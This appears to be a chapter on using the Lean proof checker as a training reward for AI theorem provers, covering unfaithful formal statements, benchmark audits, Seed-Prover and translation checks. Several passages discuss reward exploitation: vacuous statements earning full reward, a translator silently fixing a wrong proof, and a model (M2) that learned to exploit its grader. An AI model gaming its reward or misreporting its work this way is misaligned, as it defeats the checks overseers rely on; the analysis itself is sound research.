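A successful check establishes the formal statement and nothing beyond it, as *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) stresses. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a short example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The following line looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
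```

In Lean, the natural numbers ℕ include 0, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample, and the statement is false. It can't be proved, so in training it would only waste attempts. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove does more harm. If a translator of the theorem about odd numbers added the hypothesis that n is also even, no number would satisfy both conditions. The theorem would be vacuously true, and a one-line proof would earn the full reward.

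Such slips are common even in the benchmarks that researchers use to compare provers. *Ground False* audited 367 Lean statements from ProofNet, a set of undergraduate theorems, and found that 104 were false and another 100 didn't match the original text, so 56% were unfaithful. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* ran automatic checks over five widely used benchmarks and their variants and got 4,833 findings. Lean or a similar tool could certify 398 of these as real defects, such as theorems with counterexamples or contradictory hypotheses. The rest are possible defects, backed by evidence of varying strength.

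*ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, 2026) audited the released outputs of three leading provers on miniF2F, a benchmark of school and olympiad problems. The audit inspected axioms, searched for banned tactics, looked for counterexamples and scored how well each formal statement matched its problem. All 635 proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover passed the kernel, and none contained `sorry`. A stricter rule that also disallows trusting the compiler rejected 11 of the 197 Kimina proofs, because they used `native_decide`, and none of the 438 DeepSeek proofs. The Goedel-Prover-V2 release could not be audited because it contained only the benchmark's statements, with `sorry` in place of every proof.

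On DeepSeek's proofs of the miniF2F test problems, the matching score flagged 15.2% of the statements as misaligned. This figure is less certain than the kernel result because the score comes from SBERT, an embedding model that measures how similar two texts are in wording. Similar wording is a poor guide to equivalence, since the false version of Fermat's Last Theorem differs from the true one only by a missing condition. The total is believable because it came within 1.2 points of the rate that experts had found in earlier work, but SBERT and the experts may have flagged different statements. The misalignments don't count against the prover, which only had to prove statements written by the people who compiled the benchmark.

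If the laboratory fixes the statement in advance, the model being trained to write proofs can exploit flaws in it but can't replace it with one that is easier to prove.

### Seed-Prover

ByteDance trained Seed-Prover, a large language model, with this kind of reward (*Seed-Prover*, 2025). The model receives a formal statement, reasons, and writes Lean code, and its main reward depends on whether Lean accepts the proof.

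The model states and proves lemmas before it attempts the theorem. In a toy example, it proves the lemmas 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + (1 + 1) = 3, then combines them to prove that 1 + 2 = 3. Older provers put such facts inside a single block of code, which passes or fails as a whole. When the lemmas are separate, Lean can confirm some of them even if the main proof fails. The system can then identify which parts are still missing and combine lemmas from different attempts.

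Proved lemmas give the search some of the information that a seven-point score gives a model trained with a grader. This information is more reliable, because the kernel has checked each lemma, but it is a weaker indication of progress, because a proved lemma may be useless. A marking scheme is at least meant to identify which intermediate results matter.

When an attempt fails, Seed-Prover revises it using Lean's error messages, the lemmas already proved and its own summary of what it has tried. On the hardest problems it also proposes thousands of conjectures about the objects in the problem, tries to prove them, and makes the proved ones available for the main proof. The system proved 78.1% of the past IMO problems available in Lean and more than half of PutnamBench. At the 2025 IMO it proved five of the six problems. A separate geometry program handled Problem 2, because Lean had little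 support for olympiad geometry. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes a successor to Seed-Prover that solved 88% of PutnamBench, and 11 of the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam within nine hours.

Provers of this kind often need many attempts. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey, lists the budgets behind the scores on miniF2F:

| Prover | Date | Solved | Budget per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, 7 billion parameters | August 2024 | 63.5% | 32 search runs of 6,400 generations |
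| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 671 billion | April 2025 | 88.9% | 8,192 attempts |
| Kimina-Prover, 72 billion, with further training on the test problems | July 2025 | 92.2% | up to about 42,000 attempts |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32 billion | August 2025 | 92.6% | 1,024 attempts |

The budgets aren't strictly comparable, because a generation in a search may be shorter than a full attempt and some systems repair failed proofs. Still, the last prover scored higher than the first using a small fraction of the attempts.

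A problem counts as solved if any attempt passes, so allowing large numbers of attempts is safe only with a reliable checker. A grader that accepted one wrong proof in a thousand would almost certainly pass at least one of 8,192 wrong attempts, if its mistakes were independent. DeepSeekMath-V2's search guards against this by requiring 64 favourable critiques of a proof, whereas one proof accepted by Lean is enough.

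### Translating ordinary proofs into Lean

One could try to use Lean to reward proofs written in ordinary language by having a language model translate each proof into Lean and rewarding the proof writer if the translation passes. However, Lean would then be checking the translation rather than the original proof.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, separate two tasks that often go by the same name. In the easier one, the formal statement is already correct, and the translator succeeds if it produces any Lean proof of it. In the harder one, every definition, statement and argument of the original has to keep its meaning. Success at the easier task doesn't show that the written proof was correct. Like MiniMax's rewriting model, a translator could repair the flawed odd-number proof without reporting the change, and the proof writer would be rewarded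 for an incorrect proof.

Bastounis and colleagues show mismatches of this kind between written proofs and their Lean versions, including one for OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. In such cases the Lean theorem is still proved, but Lean has not checked the written argument. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem. This is a worst-case result about all possible texts, so it doesn't estimate how often translators fail on ordinary ones.

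*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) examined 314 Lean statements that came from ordinary-language problems and that a prover had proved. An automatic check classified 73.6% of them as true and not trivial, but a closer reading of 45 examples led to an estimate that only about 43% captured the problem. The failures included 22.9% of statements that just equated something with itself, and others that asserted a true side fact. For a problem whose answer is 129, one statement was that there is a number greater than 125 that equals 129. Lean accepted it because it is true, but it leaves out the problem's condition.

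The 43% is rough because one person read only six examples from each of the main categories. The share could plausibly be from a quarter to nearly three fifths. Even at the higher figure, the reward would be poor.

The obvious remedy is to check each translation before trusting it. *FaithSieve* (2026), a system that grades ordinary proofs with the help of Lean evidence, has a language model compare each formal statement with the text it came from. Two experts independently judged 135 of these statements:

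| Experts' judgement | Model accepted | Model rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 105 | 10 |
| Unfaithful | 13 | 7 |

The check's precision was 89%, but accepting every statement would have given 85%, because 115 of the 135 statements were faithful. The model accepted 13 of the 20 unfaithful statements. These 13 statements had added assumptions, trivial content or a weakened conclusion, and some had more than one of these faults. If half of all statements had been unfaithful, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 58%.

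Added assumptions are easy to miss because `#print axioms` doesn't list them. If a translator added the hypothesis that k is even to a lemma, Lean would correctly report no extra axioms. *KAPPA* (2026), in which language-model agents use Lean to check the proofs in statistics papers, has a script that reports which hypotheses each proof uses. It treats an outside result as a condition of the theorem only when the proof needs it. A person or a model still has to decide whether the paper made those assumptions.

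Checks by language models are also inconsistent. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) examined ten pairs of translations in which GPT-5.2 had accepted one and rejected the other. Lean proved the two statements equivalent in nine of the ten pairs. One pair consisted of identical text, which GPT-5.2 had graded 10 the first time and 2 the second. So a reward based on translation still needs a language-model grader, although the grader only has to judge statements.

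It is not yet clear whether models would learn to exploit this. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) gave 303 logic problems to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 and had them write their own Lean axioms, which would have made cheating easy. Between 87% and 99% of the outputs compiled. The paper found no systematic gaming when the model wrote the axioms and the proof together. But the models were not being trained on this reward, and M2 learned to exploit its grader during training.

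A failed translation doesn't show that the proof is wrong, because the translator may have garbled it or the prover may be too weak to fill in the details. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge* therefore treats a missing Lean proof as unresolved, not as evidence against the original. In training, a team can leave an attempt unresolved only by discarding it, and on hard problems that could mean discarding most attempts.

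### How far Lean reached in late 2026

The most common objection to Lean as a reward used to be that it covered too little mathematics, but that objection has weakened quickly. According to Lean's project timeline, Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof Nexus in May 2026, with autonomous proofs of nine problems posed by Paul Erdős.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that in August a team of Claude agents produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The agents worked largely autonomously and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib. In October, Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million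 lines. The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record that the team had to resolve. In November, Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians checked with con-leche.

Lean coverage is still uneven. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, and about 45% came with some Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew the three over a sign error, which broke the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also reports that OpenAI revised 14 others, partly to repair proofs. Lean's kernel catches sign errors that break an argument, but none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code, according to Xena.

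For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4 of the same paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume it did.

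Stating a theorem can also take a lot of work. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. The statement of Axiom's theorem relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked all the ones for the 26 exceptional groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom proved it. A wrong definition would probably leave a real group off the list and make the theorem false, so his reasoning is sound, though it doesn't settle the question.

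Training needs thousands of statements, too many to give each one this much attention. Olympiad problems are easier to formalize because most of them use only notions that Mathlib already defines. The kernel checks proofs in research mathematics just as reliably, but anyone using it as a reward there must first write and check the missing definitions.

### The two rewards compared

| | Language-model grader | Lean |
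|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | None. GPT-5.5 accepted 27% of the wrong proofs in Kong and colleagues' test | The formal statement follows from the axioms, barring a kernel bug |
| Typical failure | A plausible wrong proof passes | The statement doesn't match the problem, or a sound idea earns nothing because its code fails |
| Coverage | Any proof in ordinary language | Problems whose definitions exist in Lean |
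| Partial credit | Easy to give, but noisy | Usually none for the whole proof, though lemmas or single tactics can earn it |
| Cost | One or more model calls per proof, plus a marking scheme in some systems | Cheap checking, but often many attempts, and someone must formalise the problem |
| Readability | Ordinary prose, sometimes padded to please the grader | Long code that few people can follow |

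Rewarding single tactics tells the model that a step is legal, not that it helps, since a valid tactic may lead nowhere.

Larger Lean proofs are harder to read. Most of the Fermat code is machine-written, and Anthropic acknowledges that it isn't yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory when he tried to compile the code, and he could confirm the proof only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A mathematician who wants to know why a theorem holds will learn more from a good written proof, even one that no program has checked.

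The contest results don't clearly favour either reward. At the 2025 IMO, Seed-Prover solved five of the six problems using Lean's verdicts and a geometry program, and DeepSeekMath-V2 also solved five, using its own grader and a very large search. Experts had to read DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs to establish its score, but for Seed-Prover's Lean proofs they only had to read the statements.
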